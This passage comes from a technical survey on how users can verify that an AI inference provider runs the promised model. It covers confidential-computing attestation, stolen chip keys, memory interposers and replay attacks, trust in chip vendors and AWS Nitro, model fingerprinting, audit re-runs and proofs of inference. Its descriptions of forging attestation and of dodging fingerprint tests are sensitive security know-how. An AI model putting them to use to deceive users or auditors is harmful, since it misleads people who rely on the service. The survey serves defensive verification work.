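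Both tricks leave evidence, because a report can be tied to a particular chip through an identifier in the report or its certificate, and the attacker can't change that identifier without another chip's key. If a provider used one stolen key for 10,000 machines, all 10,000 would appear to have the same processor. A single user would see only an ordinary report, but users who published the identifiers they received could discover that one processor was handling an implausible share of the traffic. To avoid this, the provider could extract keys from fifty machines, so that each identifier appears on only 200 machines.

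Intel, like AMD, can revoke a stolen key only after learning of the theft. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a question on Intel's public forum, Elod describes a harder case, in which someone could extract a key months or years before a processor goes into service, for example from a used processor that they then sell, and use the key later. Elod asks how long Intel takes to reject a stolen key, and whether auditing and sealing a machine would restore trust in it. The question had no replies as of November 2025.

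Installing a security update helps to some extent. Intel's provisioning key depends on the platform's version, so the update gives the processor a new key, and clients that require the new version should then reject the stolen key. But an owner who still has the machine can repeat the attack.

### Proving that the machine is in a data centre

The first group of remedies are meant to prove who holds the machine, on the assumption that whoever holds it can break it. They are useful when the inference provider and the infrastructure provider are separate companies. Suppose a small company sells answers from an open model and advertises that it runs on Google's cloud. If the user can confirm that the server is in Google's data centre, the small company can't attach an interposer to it, though the user still has to trust Google.

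Rezabek and colleagues, several of whom work at Flashbots, designed a protocol for this called Data Center Execution Assurance. It adds a TPM chip as a second source of evidence:

1. The cloud provider certifies that the TPM belongs to a machine in its data centre.
2. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of the TPM's public signing key into its own attestation report.
3. The client sends a nonce and receives the attestation report together with a statement signed by the TPM.
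4. The client checks both signatures and confirms that the TPM's key matches the hash. It also compares the records of the start-up process that appear in both.

The protocol is meant to stop an operator who runs the TEE at home and forwards every request for a TPM statement to a rented cloud server. The home machine's report lists a different TPM key from the one that signed the cloud server's statement, so the mismatch reveals the attack. On rented bare-metal servers, where the tenant controls all the host's software, the TPM releases its signing key only if the server has started approved software.

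The security proof assumes that nobody can forge the chip's signature, even though the protocol is meant to respond to stolen signing keys. An operator with a stolen Intel key could forge a report that names the rented server's TPM key and copies the expected start-up records, and might then be able to combine it with a genuine TPM statement. The client can prevent this by also checking that the chip named in the report belongs to the cloud provider.

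The TPM is also slow, taking roughly 300 to 550 milliseconds to produce a statement, according to figures *TEE Anchor* cites. The prototype runs on Google Cloud with Intel TDX. AMD's technology lacks the run-time registers the protocol needs.

### Lists of approved processors

Checking the chip's identifier against a list is simpler, and it works even if the attacker can forge reports. An attacker who steals a key from a processor outside Google's data centre can use it to forge a measurement, but the key's certificate identifies the processor it came from, so the attacker can't claim the identifier of a processor inside the data centre.

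Google now publishes such a list for its TDX machines. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* explains that the client takes the identifier from the certificate that comes with the report and looks it up in a public registry. The entry gives the machine's region and when Google last issued its attestation certificates. Google also puts a hash of the customer's project, zone and virtual machine number into the report, which shows that the report belongs to that customer's machine. Flashbots has built the registry check into its verification software but would prefer a method that every provider could use.

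Intel has proposed a more general method, called Platform Ownership Endorsements. The owner of a machine signs a statement that it owns the machine with a given identifier, and the client compares that identifier with the one in the attestation evidence. The identifier changes when the owner resets the machine, so a reset before a sale makes the old endorsement useless. In the Intel forum post *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, Benny_Intel announced the first version of a tool for collecting these identifiers.

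An endorsement can remain valid after it stops being true. The draft standard, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), defines no way to revoke an individual endorsement. Intel's tool makes each one valid for five years by default, though the draft recommends shorter periods. Flashbots points out that someone who steals an endorsed server and doesn't reset it can keep presenting it as part of the cloud until the endorsement expires or the owner acts. A dishonest data centre could also hand over endorsed machines without resetting them.

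*TEE Anchor*, a paper from September 2026, applies the same idea to AMD and Arm as well as Intel. An organisation signs a certificate for the identifier of each processor it manages, and the client checks this certificate after the usual attestation. In tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds. The organisation also publishes its own list of withdrawn certificates, so it can cut off a compromised machine without waiting for the chip vendor.

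AMD has a narrower version. It gives registered cloud providers attestation keys that identify the provider, so a report signed with such a key shows which provider's machine it came from. The option exists only for SEV-SNP and, in principle, only for cloud providers.

*TEE Anchor* assumes that the attacker can't get at the organisation's own machines. It makes the organisation responsible for physical security and suggests resetting new machines before use, in case someone has already stolen their keys. The client therefore learns which organisation has the machine, which addresses the worry that a reseller is using a server in its office. But if the user suspects the organisation itself, the certificate is only another promise from that organisation. Bronk and colleagues make much the same point about Intel's scheme, where an endorsement is only as trustworthy as its signer.

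Knowing who signed a list of endorsed servers could make the list more useful. If a laboratory owns its servers and keeps them in a locked cage at somebody else's data centre, users can tell from its endorsement that the laboratory, not a reseller, is responsible for them. The building's owner can still get into the cage, so somebody has to watch it.

### Inspections and sealed machines

The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of companies that mostly work with blockchains, tries to avoid relying on the owner's word. Its members inspect machines in person and record which facility holds each processor. iExec's *Proof of Cloud* describes these facilities as having biometric locks and armed guards. According to zkVerify (2025), a member of the group, several members check and sign each entry in the public registry, and no member can change it alone. New entries need a majority vote.

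Outside inspectors give the user evidence that a provider can't produce alone. But an inspection covers only the machine's state on the day of the visit, and someone could fit an interposer within minutes afterward. The alliance's evidence can therefore include tamper-evident radio tags, which are meant to reveal later interference. A sealed enclosure around the whole server would serve the same purpose, provided that opening it leaves a mark or destroys the keys inside.

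A seal is least reliable against a provider, which has unlimited time alone with the machine and can buy identical seals to practise on. Technicians also need to get inside the enclosure to replace failed parts, and each repair needs a witness or a new inspection. This seems practical for a handful of servers running a sensitive model, but in a cloud with hundreds of thousands of servers, independent inspectors could probably check only a sample.

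Sealing a server also doesn't protect against the use of a processor key that somebody extracted before the inspection. Reports forged with that key will carry an identifier that the alliance has approved. To prevent this, the inspectors would have to see the machine receive new keys after they seal it.

### Memory encryption that would resist the owner

All of the remedies so far depend on a person or organisation near the machine. Better memory encryption could protect the user from the owner directly, and Intel already sells part of it. Its newer server processors have an optional mode that stores a short authentication code with every 64 bytes of memory. The code depends on a secret key, the encrypted data and the data's address, so changing the data or moving it should make the check fail. With a 28-bit code, a random change has about a one in 268 million chance of passing.

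Intel (2026) lists what each mode is meant to do against physical attacks:

| Protection against physical attacks | Ordinary mode | Mode with authentication codes |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping data secret | Partial | Partial |
| Detecting changes | No | Partial |
| Detecting replayed data | No | No |

The codes should make an attack like Battering RAM harder, and Intel recommends them for this. They are available from the fifth generation of its Xeon server processors. Intel says the researchers demonstrated Battering RAM on the third generation, with DDR4 memory, so the codes don't help those machines. They don't stop TEE.fail on newer machines either, because an interposer that only reads data changes nothing that a code could detect.

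An attacker can also defeat the codes by replay, which means saving a block of memory with its code and later restoring both to the same address. The check passes because the code still matches the block. To detect this, the processor needs a record of which version is the latest, such as a counter that increases with every write. Including the counter in the encryption would also give the same data a new ciphertext each time it is written, so the attacker could no longer build a dictionary.

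The counters are far too large to keep inside a processor. A terabyte of memory contains about 17 billion blocks of 64 bytes, so an 8-byte counter for each block would take up 137 GB in total. The counters therefore have to sit in the same exposed memory, where an attacker could replay them too. A tree of hashes, like the one that protects the weights on disk, can solve this if its root stays in the processor. But unlike the weights on disk, memory changes constantly, and every write would have to update the tree up to a node stored securely in the processor.

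The older SGX for personal computers protected against replay, and its ciphertext changed with every write. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up both protections when it expanded the encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. De Meulemeester and Wilke list two principled remedies: strong cryptography, which they note Intel, AMD and Arm have all abandoned, and building the memory into the same package as the processor. The second leaves no module to swap and no socket for an interposer, but it limits memory capacity and prevents the owner from adding more.

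In the meantime, software can provide some protection. Intel encrypts memory in blocks of 16 bytes, so a program could store 8 bytes of a secret next to 8 bytes that change with every write. The ciphertext would then change each time, but the secret would take up twice the space. Adding a random value once isn't enough, because it only makes the attacker's dictionary larger. Changing the adjacent bytes on every write might protect a signing key, and Intel could do this in its own enclaves. But Chuang and colleagues show with Secret Network that protecting those enclaves alone leaves other programs' keys exposed.

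A complete fix needs new hardware. Intel told the researchers that a microcode update can't change the encryption in existing processors, and in 2026 *TEE Anchor* described waiting for a robust replacement as unrealistic.

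## Who vouches for the chip

Better memory encryption would protect the user from the cloud provider, but not from the chip vendor. The user believes an attestation report because the vendor certified the key that signed it. Attestation therefore moves the user's trust from the cloud provider to the chip vendor, which on some clouds is the same company.

### From the report to the root key

AMD's certificate chain has three levels, according to Asad and colleagues. A root key certifies an intermediate key for each processor family, the intermediate key certifies each chip's attestation key, and the chip signs the report with that key. AMD keeps the root key in hardware security modules, devices that sign with a key without releasing it, and uses it only to certify intermediate keys. AMD uses the intermediate keys more often, because a chip gets a new attestation key with each firmware version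 and AMD has to keep signing certificates long after it has sold the chip.

AMD can issue these certificates without contacting the chip, which suggests that it holds a lot of secret material. The three version numbers that Shen and Qin describe each run from 0 to 255, so a chip has 256³, or about 16.8 million, possible attestation keys. AMD could have computed all the public keys at the factory, but more likely it keeps each chip's root seed, or something derived from it, and computes public keys as needed. If so, someone who copied AMD's database of these secrets could sign reports for every chip in it, whereas extracting the seed from a Milan processor exposes only that chip.

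### What a vendor could do

A dishonest, coerced or hacked vendor could defeat attestation in at least four ways:

| Action | Effect | What outsiders might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Certify a key held outside any chip | The key's holder can forge any report | A chip identifier that belongs to no real chip |
| Sign altered firmware for a few machines | Those chips report false measurements | Nothing, if the firmware has the usual version number |
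| Withhold a revocation | Clients keep accepting a stolen key | The missing entry, if the theft is public |
| Build in a flaw | Anyone who knows the flaw can use it | A flaw that looks like an honest mistake |

A false certificate would be hard to spot because AMD's server gives out certificates one at a time, each for a particular chip and version, so outsiders have no complete list to search. Major browsers dealt with a similar problem by requiring website certificates to appear in public logs. If clients required the same of attestation certificates, a vendor would have to publish a false one before they accepted it.

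AMD's reports identify the firmware by version number, not by hash, so a client can't distinguish two firmware images with the same number. Intel's reports include a hash of the TDX module, the Intel software that manages confidential virtual machines. A client can at least check that it gets the same module as everyone else.

The vendor's signing powers matter little if the user only fears a provider that wants to save money. To use them to serve a quantised model, the provider would have to persuade AMD to risk its server business to save the provider money. A government that can order a vendor to sign something and keep quiet is a more serious concern, and so is an intruder in the vendor's systems. The intruder could get false certificates signed by controlling the system that submits them, without stealing the root key.

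Asad and colleagues see an advantage in concentrating trust, because a failure at AMD would be "a single well-defined event" instead of a risk spread over many parties. That is true of a flaw that researchers publish, but users might never learn of a secret order or an undetected intrusion, so they wouldn't know when to stop accepting reports.

### When the cloud signs for itself

Amazon Web Services (AWS) builds its own TEE system, Nitro, from custom circuit boards, a security chip and a small hypervisor. An enclave requests an attestation document from the hypervisor. AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* explains that the hypervisor is the root of trust for attestation and that Amazon's own certificate authority signs the document. Much like an AMD report, the document contains a hash of the enclave's image and can include a nonce and a public key, but no outside company certifies any of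 it.

If Amazon wanted to replace a laboratory's 70-billion-parameter model with a quantised version, it could put the expected hash, the user's nonce and a public key of its choice into a document and sign it. Every check would pass, and Amazon wouldn't need to steal a key or exploit a flaw. A matching hash therefore can't show that Amazon is honest, only that no one without control of Amazon's keys or hypervisor, such as a company renting the machine, changed the software.

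This is still useful to a user who buys answers from a small company that rents from AWS, because Amazon vouches for software that the small company controls. It is much less useful when Amazon also sells the answers, as with Bedrock.

The same authority signs attestation documents for whole virtual machines, according to AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document*. Huawei Cloud likewise signs those for its own enclaves.

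AWS also tells clients to turn off revocation checks. This is reasonable for the certificates that sign individual documents, which expire after about three hours. But the root certificate lasts 30 years, and if its key leaked, every client would have to replace its stored copy of the certificate.

### What NCC Group examined

Attestation can't reveal dishonesty by Amazon, so customers have to rely more on outside reviews. AWS hired NCC Group, a British security company, to review Nitro in early 2023. Liguori quotes NCC Group's finding of "no gaps in the Nitro System that would compromise" AWS's claims in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*.

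Four of the seven claims were that Amazon's employees have no way to log in to a host, reach a customer's stored data, or read encrypted network traffic, and that the administrators' interfaces can't access customers' content. Two were that those interfaces always require authorisation and always log their use. The last was that hosts run only tested and signed software from an approved distribution service.

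The review supported all seven claims, but it assessed only the design. In *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs*, the German version of NCC Group's report, Redford and Kuan (2023) say they interviewed Nitro engineers and read AWS's design documents. They did no practical tests and did not examine the implementation of individual components in detail. They also could not guarantee that AWS's information was correct or that the real system matched the design.

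The design review did not cover the hypervisor, the firmware, the Nitro boards or the physical security of the data centres. The hypervisor is the most important omission for attestation because it produces the attestation documents. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that a third party has verified AWS's restrictions on its operators, but this overstates what a design review can show. They also note that AWS includes these restrictions in its service terms, which gives customers a contractual promise, but customers would have to discover a breach before they could enforce it.

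The claims are also limited to what employees can do without Amazon's approval. Redford and Kuan conclude that even a malicious Nitro developer couldn't add unauthorised functions to the software. But if Amazon's management approved a hypervisor that signed false documents, the change would be authorised and the hosts would accept it.

Redford and Kuan also argue that Amazon has no business reason to give its staff access to customers' data. This argument is weaker for model integrity, because a provider would save money by serving a cheaper model.

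### A hypervisor with a proof

In June 2026, AWS released machines that use the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small program that keeps virtual machines apart. InfoQ (2026), citing The New Stack, describes them as the first machines in a major public cloud with formally verified isolation in production. *Nitro Isolation Engine*, an announcement to researchers, reports roughly 260,000 lines of models and proofs that the proof-checking program Isabelle/HOL has verified. The proofs show, among other things, that the engine meets its specification. The engine controls the tables that determine which physical memory each virtual machine can reach, so an error there could let one machine read or change another's memory.

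The proofs cover part of the implementation that NCC Group did not examine, but they don't show which program Amazon is running. Kang's systems get evidence of that from an outside vendor's chip. With the Nitro Isolation Engine, Amazon designs the processor, writes the program and signs the attestation.

AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs. They could then check whether the specification omits anything important, such as a guarantee that a running enclave cannot be changed. They would still need independent evidence that Amazon's servers run the version they inspected.

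### The cloud's own accelerators

An NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode adds a signature from a company other than the cloud provider. A provider can't offer this for accelerators it designs itself. Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, reports that in December AWS presented its latest accelerator, Trainium4, and plans to add two million NVIDIA GPUs over two years. Google and Microsoft also design accelerators for their own clouds.

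A user whose model runs on such a chip needs to know whether the chip produces an attestation report, what the report covers, and whether the link to the processor is encrypted. Even if the answers are good, the user still has to trust the provider, because the provider signs the report.

Pairing the accelerator with an AMD or Intel processor would help somewhat, because the processor's report could show which weights the measured software checked and sent to the accelerator. The user would then have outside evidence of what was sent, but would still have to trust the provider about what the accelerator did with the weights.

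### Keys that cloud providers load

AMD offers a *loaded key*, formally the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key, for cloud providers that don't want reports to reveal which chip signed them. AMD keeps the seeds for these keys and issues the certificates, and the provider installs the keys on its machines. Shen and Qin explain that the chip's own attestation key secures the transfer. The provider should therefore be unable to read the key it installs, so it can't sign whatever it likes, whereas Amazon can with Nitro.

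Asad and colleagues consider the two kinds of key equivalent, except that a loaded key doesn't identify the chip. This difference is significant if the user suspects fraud, because a chip identifier can reveal that many machines are using one stolen key. Honest machines with a loaded key also share a certificate without a chip identifier, so machines sharing a stolen key would look no different.

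The provider's other servers use the same key, so a leak would also affect more machines, and revoking the key would cut off all of them. An owner who extracted a Milan chip's root seed could probably also unlock the loaded key sent to that chip, because the transfer depends on the chip's own secrets.

### From design to delivery

An honest vendor can still sell a chip that someone else has altered. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could change a vendor's source code or tamper with hardware before it reaches the data centre. A buyer has different evidence at each stage:

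| Stage | What could go wrong | Evidence for the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Someone plants a flaw | Partial documentation, outside reviews |
| Fabrication | The factory alters the circuit or copies the chip's secrets | Mostly the vendor's word |
| Firmware | An attacker changes the source code before the vendor signs it | The vendor's signature and the version number |
| Motherboard and memory | A supplier adds a circuit or alters a module | Start-up checks for some attacks, physical inspection |
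| Delivery | Someone swaps parts or extracts a key | Seals, custody records, new keys after arrival |

AMD designs its processors but pays other companies to manufacture them. If a factory altered the circuit and left the key intact, the chip would still have a valid certificate. Attestation compares the software's hash with an expected value and doesn't check whether the chip matches its design.

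A laboratory that buys its own servers can inspect the boards, choose the suppliers and keep custody records, while a cloud customer usually sees only the attestation report. Apple has described a more careful process for its Private Cloud Compute servers, in which it takes high-resolution images of the components before sealing each server, checks the server again at the data centre, and has an outside observer monitor the work. This is good evidence against tampering in transit, although Apple also designs the chips and runs the service.

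Attackers can also exploit the vendor's software tools. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 talk which showed that developers downloaded the tools for building SGX enclaves from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection. Someone on the network could have replaced the tools with versions that inserted malicious code into every enclave built with them.

### Letting outsiders examine the chip

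*Caliptra* is an open design for the part of a chip that holds its identity keys and measures its firmware. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA launched it in 2022, and chip designers can build it into their own products. Competitors and independent researchers can examine its circuit description and firmware, so a deliberate flaw would be harder to hide than in a secret design. By contrast, Shen and Qin had to reverse-engineer AMD's protection of the root seed because AMD publishes no documentation on it.

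An open design doesn't prove that the factory followed it, because a buyer can't compute the hash of a circuit. Someone can take a chip apart and photograph its layers, but this destroys the chip and leaves some doubt about other chips. Published firmware is easier to check if outsiders can compile it and get the same binary that the vendor signed. AMD has published only part of its security firmware, so outsiders can't yet check all of it this way.

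Large customers can often get access that individual users can't. Google, whose cloud runs on AMD and Intel processors, has reviewed Intel's TDX. It also found the flaw in AMD's microcode check, which relied on an insecure hash function. Pattern Labs and Anthropic repeat advice from the research organisation RAND that owners of the most sensitive models should employ experts to search for unknown flaws in such components.

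These reviews protect Google's customers from mistakes by AMD and Intel, but they provide less protection from Google, which decides what to examine and publish. Reviews by several competing clouds would be more convincing than a review by one.

### Requiring two vendors to fail

When a service uses an AMD processor and an NVIDIA GPU, the user depends on both vendors. If each had an independent 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one was compromised would be 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. If an attack instead required compromising both, the chance would be 0.01², or 0.01%.

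One way to get the lower figure is to run the same model on machines from two vendors and compare the answers. That roughly doubles the cost, and small rounding differences between chips can make the answers differ even when neither copy of the model has been altered. The two machines would also need GPUs from different vendors, or NVIDIA would remain a single point of failure.

A second signing chip in the same machine would be cheaper, but if it only signs measurements that the processor sends, a compromised processor can send the expected hash. To prevent this, the second chip has to measure the software independently, which is difficult when the processor controls the memory.

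The calculation also assumes that the vendors fail independently. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA are all American companies, so one government could pressure all three. They may also share factories, software libraries and cryptographic methods.

### If someone can forge the signatures

AMD's reports use elliptic-curve signatures on a standard curve called P-384, as do Nitro's attestation documents, according to AWS. The private key is a number *d*, and the public key is a point *Q* on the curve:

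*Q* = *dG*

where *G* is a fixed public point. Computing *Q* from *d* is easy. The best publicly known method for recovering *d* from *Q* on an ordinary computer takes about 2¹⁹² steps, but a large enough quantum computer could do it quickly.

Certificates contain public keys, so an attacker who could compute the private key *d* from a public key could forge reports without access to the chip. If the attacker broke an intermediate or root key, they could also certify their own keys. Minimum firmware versions and lists of approved processors wouldn't help, because the attacker could put any version and identifier into the report.

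Besides quantum computers, Pattern Labs and Anthropic list mathematical breakthroughs and faster ordinary computers among the risks to attestation signatures. The newer US post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics and are meant to resist quantum computers.

Attestation will need new formats as well as new algorithms to use post-quantum signatures. ML-DSA, one of the post-quantum standards, produces 3,309-byte signatures at its middle security level, compared with 96 bytes for P-384. A whole AMD report is only about a kilobyte long and stores its signature as two 72-byte numbers. AWS's document format limits a certificate to 1,024 bytes, but an ML-DSA public key at that level takes up 1,952 bytes alone. AWS's verification guide describes only the elliptic-curve method. Caliptra's second version adds ML-DSA, which gives future chips a way to switch.

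Chips already in use are harder to fix. AMD's root seed is a random secret that isn't tied to elliptic curves, so new firmware could in principle derive an ML-DSA key from it, and AMD could certify that key. But the code that checks the first firmware at start-up can't change after manufacture. An attacker who could forge the signature it accepts could run their own firmware and take the new key, so a software update might never make such a chip safe.

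During the transition, a new chip could sign each report with both methods, and clients could reject any report unless both signatures are valid. An attacker would then have to break both methods to forge a report. The hashes of the software and weights are less of a concern, because known quantum algorithms speed up the search for a matching file much less than they speed up attacks on elliptic curves.

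Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief can break confidentiality by storing encrypted weights now and decrypting them years later. By contrast, a signature forged in ten years can't change an answer the user received today, but it could undermine signed answers the user kept as evidence, because by then anyone might be able to produce equally valid ones. Recording a hash of each signed answer in a public log now would show that the answer existed before forgery became possible.

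## Checking the model without trusting the chip

A provider with a stolen attestation key can send every user a report that passes verification and still serve a quantised model. To detect this, users need evidence that doesn't come from the chip. It can come from the model's answers, a second run of the same request on another machine, or a mathematical proof of the computation.

### Judging a model by its text

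Cai and colleagues trained their classifiers on four open models, from Mistral-7B to Qwen2-72B, and two 8-bit versions of each. They used 10,000 training answers and 1,000 test answers per version, and four different text encoders. Accuracy across the 32 tests ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, about the 50% expected from guessing. In earlier research, the same kind of classifier told unrelated models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger from smaller models in one family with about 80%. A classifier can therefore detect a crude swap, but not 8-bit quantisation.

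Benchmark scores barely differ either. Llama-3-70B scored 78.17% on MMLU, and its 8-bit version scored 77.84%. Asking the model about itself is also unreliable. A system prompt can make it claim another name, and fewer than 5% of direct questions about size or precision got a reliable answer.

A *distribution test* compares many answers from the service with many from a trusted copy of the model. It measures how often the two sets agree token by token, then estimates how likely the difference would be if both came from the same model. The Berkeley researchers used 50-token answers to 25 prompts and accepted a 5% false-alarm rate. On smaller models, the test detected the 8-bit version less than 20% of the time. It did better on larger models, but when only 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit version, its detection rate fell to about the 5% false-alarm rate. Honest providers can also fail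 the test, because different inference engines give somewhat different answers.

Log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token, reveal more about the weights. But they varied between an H100 and an older A100, and between two inference engines, even in a controlled setting. In March 2025, four of the eleven services surveyed didn't return log probabilities.

### Fingerprints from one-word answers

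Language models are bad at choosing at random, and each has its own bias. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) uses these biases to identify models. Bruckner gave 165 models on OpenRouter ten such tasks, such as picking a colour or flipping a coin, in four languages, which gives 40 combinations of task and language. Collecting all 326,047 answers cost $34.44.

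To check a service, an auditor compares its answers with those of a trusted deployment. The score is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no answers. Two halves of one model's answers typically scored 0.140, while answers from two different models typically scored 0.463. Bruckner reports the *equal error rate*, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of genuine models rejected equals the share of impostors accepted. It was 7.3% with all 40 combinations and 10.6% with eight, which take about 120 queries.

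These error rates are low enough for screening but not for accusing anyone. If 10 out of 1,000 services ran a substitute, a test with 7.3% errors in both directions would catch about nine of them and wrongly flag about 72 of the others. The experiment also used different models as substitutes, so the 7.3% doesn't measure how well the test detects a quantised copy of the right model.

A provider can also hide a substitution from this test by diverting only some of the requests. If a model always answers 42 and its substitute always answers 47, a complete swap would score 1, but diverting a fifth of the requests would score only 0.108, which is less than the typical difference between two halves of one model's answers.

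Bruckner distinguishes three grades of dishonest provider:

- An *oblivious* provider swaps the model and doesn't look for tests.
- A *filtering* provider recognises published test prompts and sends them to the real model. The auditor can respond by rewording the questions, although Bruckner hasn't yet tested whether fingerprints survive rewording.
- An *emulating* provider imitates the real model's answers to any such question. Bruckner argues that doing this well amounts to running the real model.

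The argument about emulation seems too optimistic. A provider could send requests for one-word answers to the real model, which would cost little because the answers are short, and use the cheap model for longer answers.

The survey also found that a model the vendor Writer sells as its own was as close to an open Qwen model as two halves of one model's answers are to each other. For 10 of 34 pairs of providers serving the same model, the difference scores exceeded the 5th percentile of scores for pairs of different models. Bruckner describes this threshold as more than two distinct models typically differ, which overstates the result, because 95% of pairs of different models are further apart. Bruckner doesn't allege fraud, since authorised quantisation or an update could cause the same differences.

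### Re-running a random sample

An auditor who has the weights can repeat a request on a trusted machine and compare the results. Repeating every request would double the computing, so the auditor picks some at random after the provider has answered.

Suppose the provider alters a share *q* of its answers and the auditor re-runs *n* of them. If a re-run always exposes an altered answer, the chance of missing every one is

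(1 − *q*)ⁿ

| Share of answers altered | Re-runs for a 95% chance of detection | Re-runs for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 21 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The number of re-runs needed hardly depends on the size of the service. If a provider answers a million requests a day and alters 1% of them, 299 re-runs give a 95% chance of catching it and add only 0.03% to the computing. Re-running answers works well against a provider that wants to save money, because altering very few answers saves very little. But a provider that wants to mislead one particular person might alter only one answer in a million, which 299 re-runs would miss 99.97% of the time, so that person would have to check their own answers.

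If a check exposes an altered answer only with probability *d*, the formula becomes (1 − *dq*)ⁿ. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses nearly the same formula to plan tests of a service's text, with a budget of

*n* = ln(1/δ) / (*dq*)

where δ is the acceptable chance of missing the fraud. If the provider diverts 10% of requests and each diverted answer gives itself away 30% of the time, an auditor who accepts a 5% risk needs about 100 queries. For a 4-bit copy of a small Qwen model, *d* depended heavily on the prompts. Two identical 16-bit copies also looked different on up to 3% of queries, so a single suspicious answer proves nothing.

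### How much difference to allow

Two runs of the same unaltered model can give different answers because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because each 4 disappears in the rounding, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the order in which a GPU adds numbers often depends on how many requests it is handling. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, after which the answers diverge. When the Berkeley researchers set two models to always pick the most likely token, no service's output exactly matched a local copy's in 100 queries.

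One solution is to fix the order of the additions. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system in which every honest re-run gives the same bits, so an auditor can settle a dispute by comparing the outputs. But the provider and the auditor need the same type of GPU and the same software. *DiFR* predicts that statistical tests will remain necessary because providers use different hardware and engines.

With a statistical test, the auditor can feed the provider's answer into the reference model one token at a time and judge each next token separately, so that one early difference doesn't invalidate the rest of the comparison. The auditor also needs the *seed*, the number that determines the sampler's random choices, because without it a provider could blame an unlikely token on chance. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues note the same need for the seed in a related scheme for detecting weights smuggled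 out in a model's answers.

The tolerance has to be loose enough to allow for an honest provider's rounding and tight enough to expose quantisation. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) proposes running a disputed step several times and accepting the result if the median difference is below the tolerance, because an honest provider could fail the check on one unlucky run.

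A model's *activations*, the numbers that pass between its layers, reveal much more than its text output. In a version of DiFR, the provider also sends a compressed fingerprint of these activations. According to MATS, a research training programme, this separated 4-bit from unquantised models almost perfectly after two output tokens. The method requires the provider's cooperation, though a refusal would also give the user some information.

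### Audits of secret weights

An outside auditor can't re-run a model whose weights are secret. *Trusting What You Cannot See*, by Jin and colleagues at Virginia Tech, describes a system that does the re-run on the provider's premises. The provider runs the model at full speed on ordinary accelerators, saves the activations at the boundaries between blocks of layers, and sends hashes of them to the client. The client later picks a block at random. A TEE on a CPU recomputes that block from the saved input and checks that the result matches the provider's within a tolerance.

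The TEE only has to hold one block at a time, and because neighbouring blocks share a boundary, the provider can't fabricate each block's results independently. Checking any block might reveal that the provider has quantised the whole model, but if it has tampered with only one block out of twenty, a single check has a 5% chance of picking that block.

However, the client learns the audit result from a TEE on the provider's premises, so a provider that can forge attestation reports can also forge a successful audit. Using a TEE from a different vendor, or one in the model owner's building, would avoid relying on the same key twice.

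*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a way to check inference without a TEE. The provider commits to the whole computation with a Merkle root, then reveals the activations and weights along one path through the network. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds for Llama-2-7B, and the client needed 12.44 milliseconds to check about 3.4 MB of evidence. Each check covers a small part of the computation. It also discloses a few of the weights, so the method suits open models better than secret ones.

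### Signed requests and answers

The auditor also has to know what the provider answered, because the provider can deny having written a bad answer that a user complains about. *AEX*, Guan's proposal, adds to each response a signed record containing a hash of the request, a hash of the answer and a nonce from the client.

Services usually send an answer in pieces as the model writes it. AEX computes a hash *H*ᵢ of each piece together with its position, and links the hashes:

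chainᵢ = SHA-256(chainᵢ₋₁ ‖ *H*ᵢ)

The starting value includes the hash of the request. If someone inserts, removes or reorders a piece, the final value changes, and if someone cuts the answer short, the final signature is missing. A gateway allowed to rewrite requests or answers can sign a receipt for each change, so the client can tell an authorised edit from tampering. The client can also have the record list the settings it left out, so a gateway can't quietly add one.

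Without a TEE, the signature proves only that the holder of the key vouches for this answer to this request. A provider can serve a quantised model and still sign every answer correctly. Guan states that AEX doesn't prove which weights the provider used or rule out a hidden prompt.

The signature is still useful for re-runs. If the signed response includes the seed, the settings and a hash of the weights, the provider has committed to them before it knows which answers the auditor will check. An auditor who finds a mismatch can show it to a court or a regulator, and the provider can't claim somebody made up the answer.

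### Proofs of the whole computation

A cryptographic proof of inference can replace the re-run. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, such as a Merkle root. It then sends each answer with a proof that the model with these weights produced it from the user's prompt. The user can check the proof without the weights. The proof is *zero-knowledge* if it also reveals nothing about them.

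To make such a proof, the prover writes the computation as a large set of equations and encodes the intermediate values as polynomials. Checking every equation would take about as long as running the model, so the verifier checks the polynomials at random points. Two different polynomials of degree *D* in one variable agree at no more than *D* points. If there are *N* points to choose from, a false claim passes one check with probability at most *D*/*N*. With *D* = 3 and *N* = 2¹²⁴, that probability is practically zero. A hash of the prover's earlier messages determines the points, so the prover can't choose ones where a false claim would pass.

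The equations need exact whole numbers, but the models run on rounded fractions. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) therefore replaces the model with an integer-only version. The arithmetic is modulo a prime of about 2³¹, so numbers can wrap around. Modulo 7, for example, 12 wraps around to 5, so a dishonest prover could claim that 3 × 4 = 5. *Sable* prevents this by limiting the size of every value.

Using integers changes the model's behaviour. For Qwen2.5-32B, the integer version's most likely token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. Two Qwen3 models lost at most 1.7 points on two standard benchmarks. The provider has to serve the integer version, because the proof doesn't apply to answers from the original.

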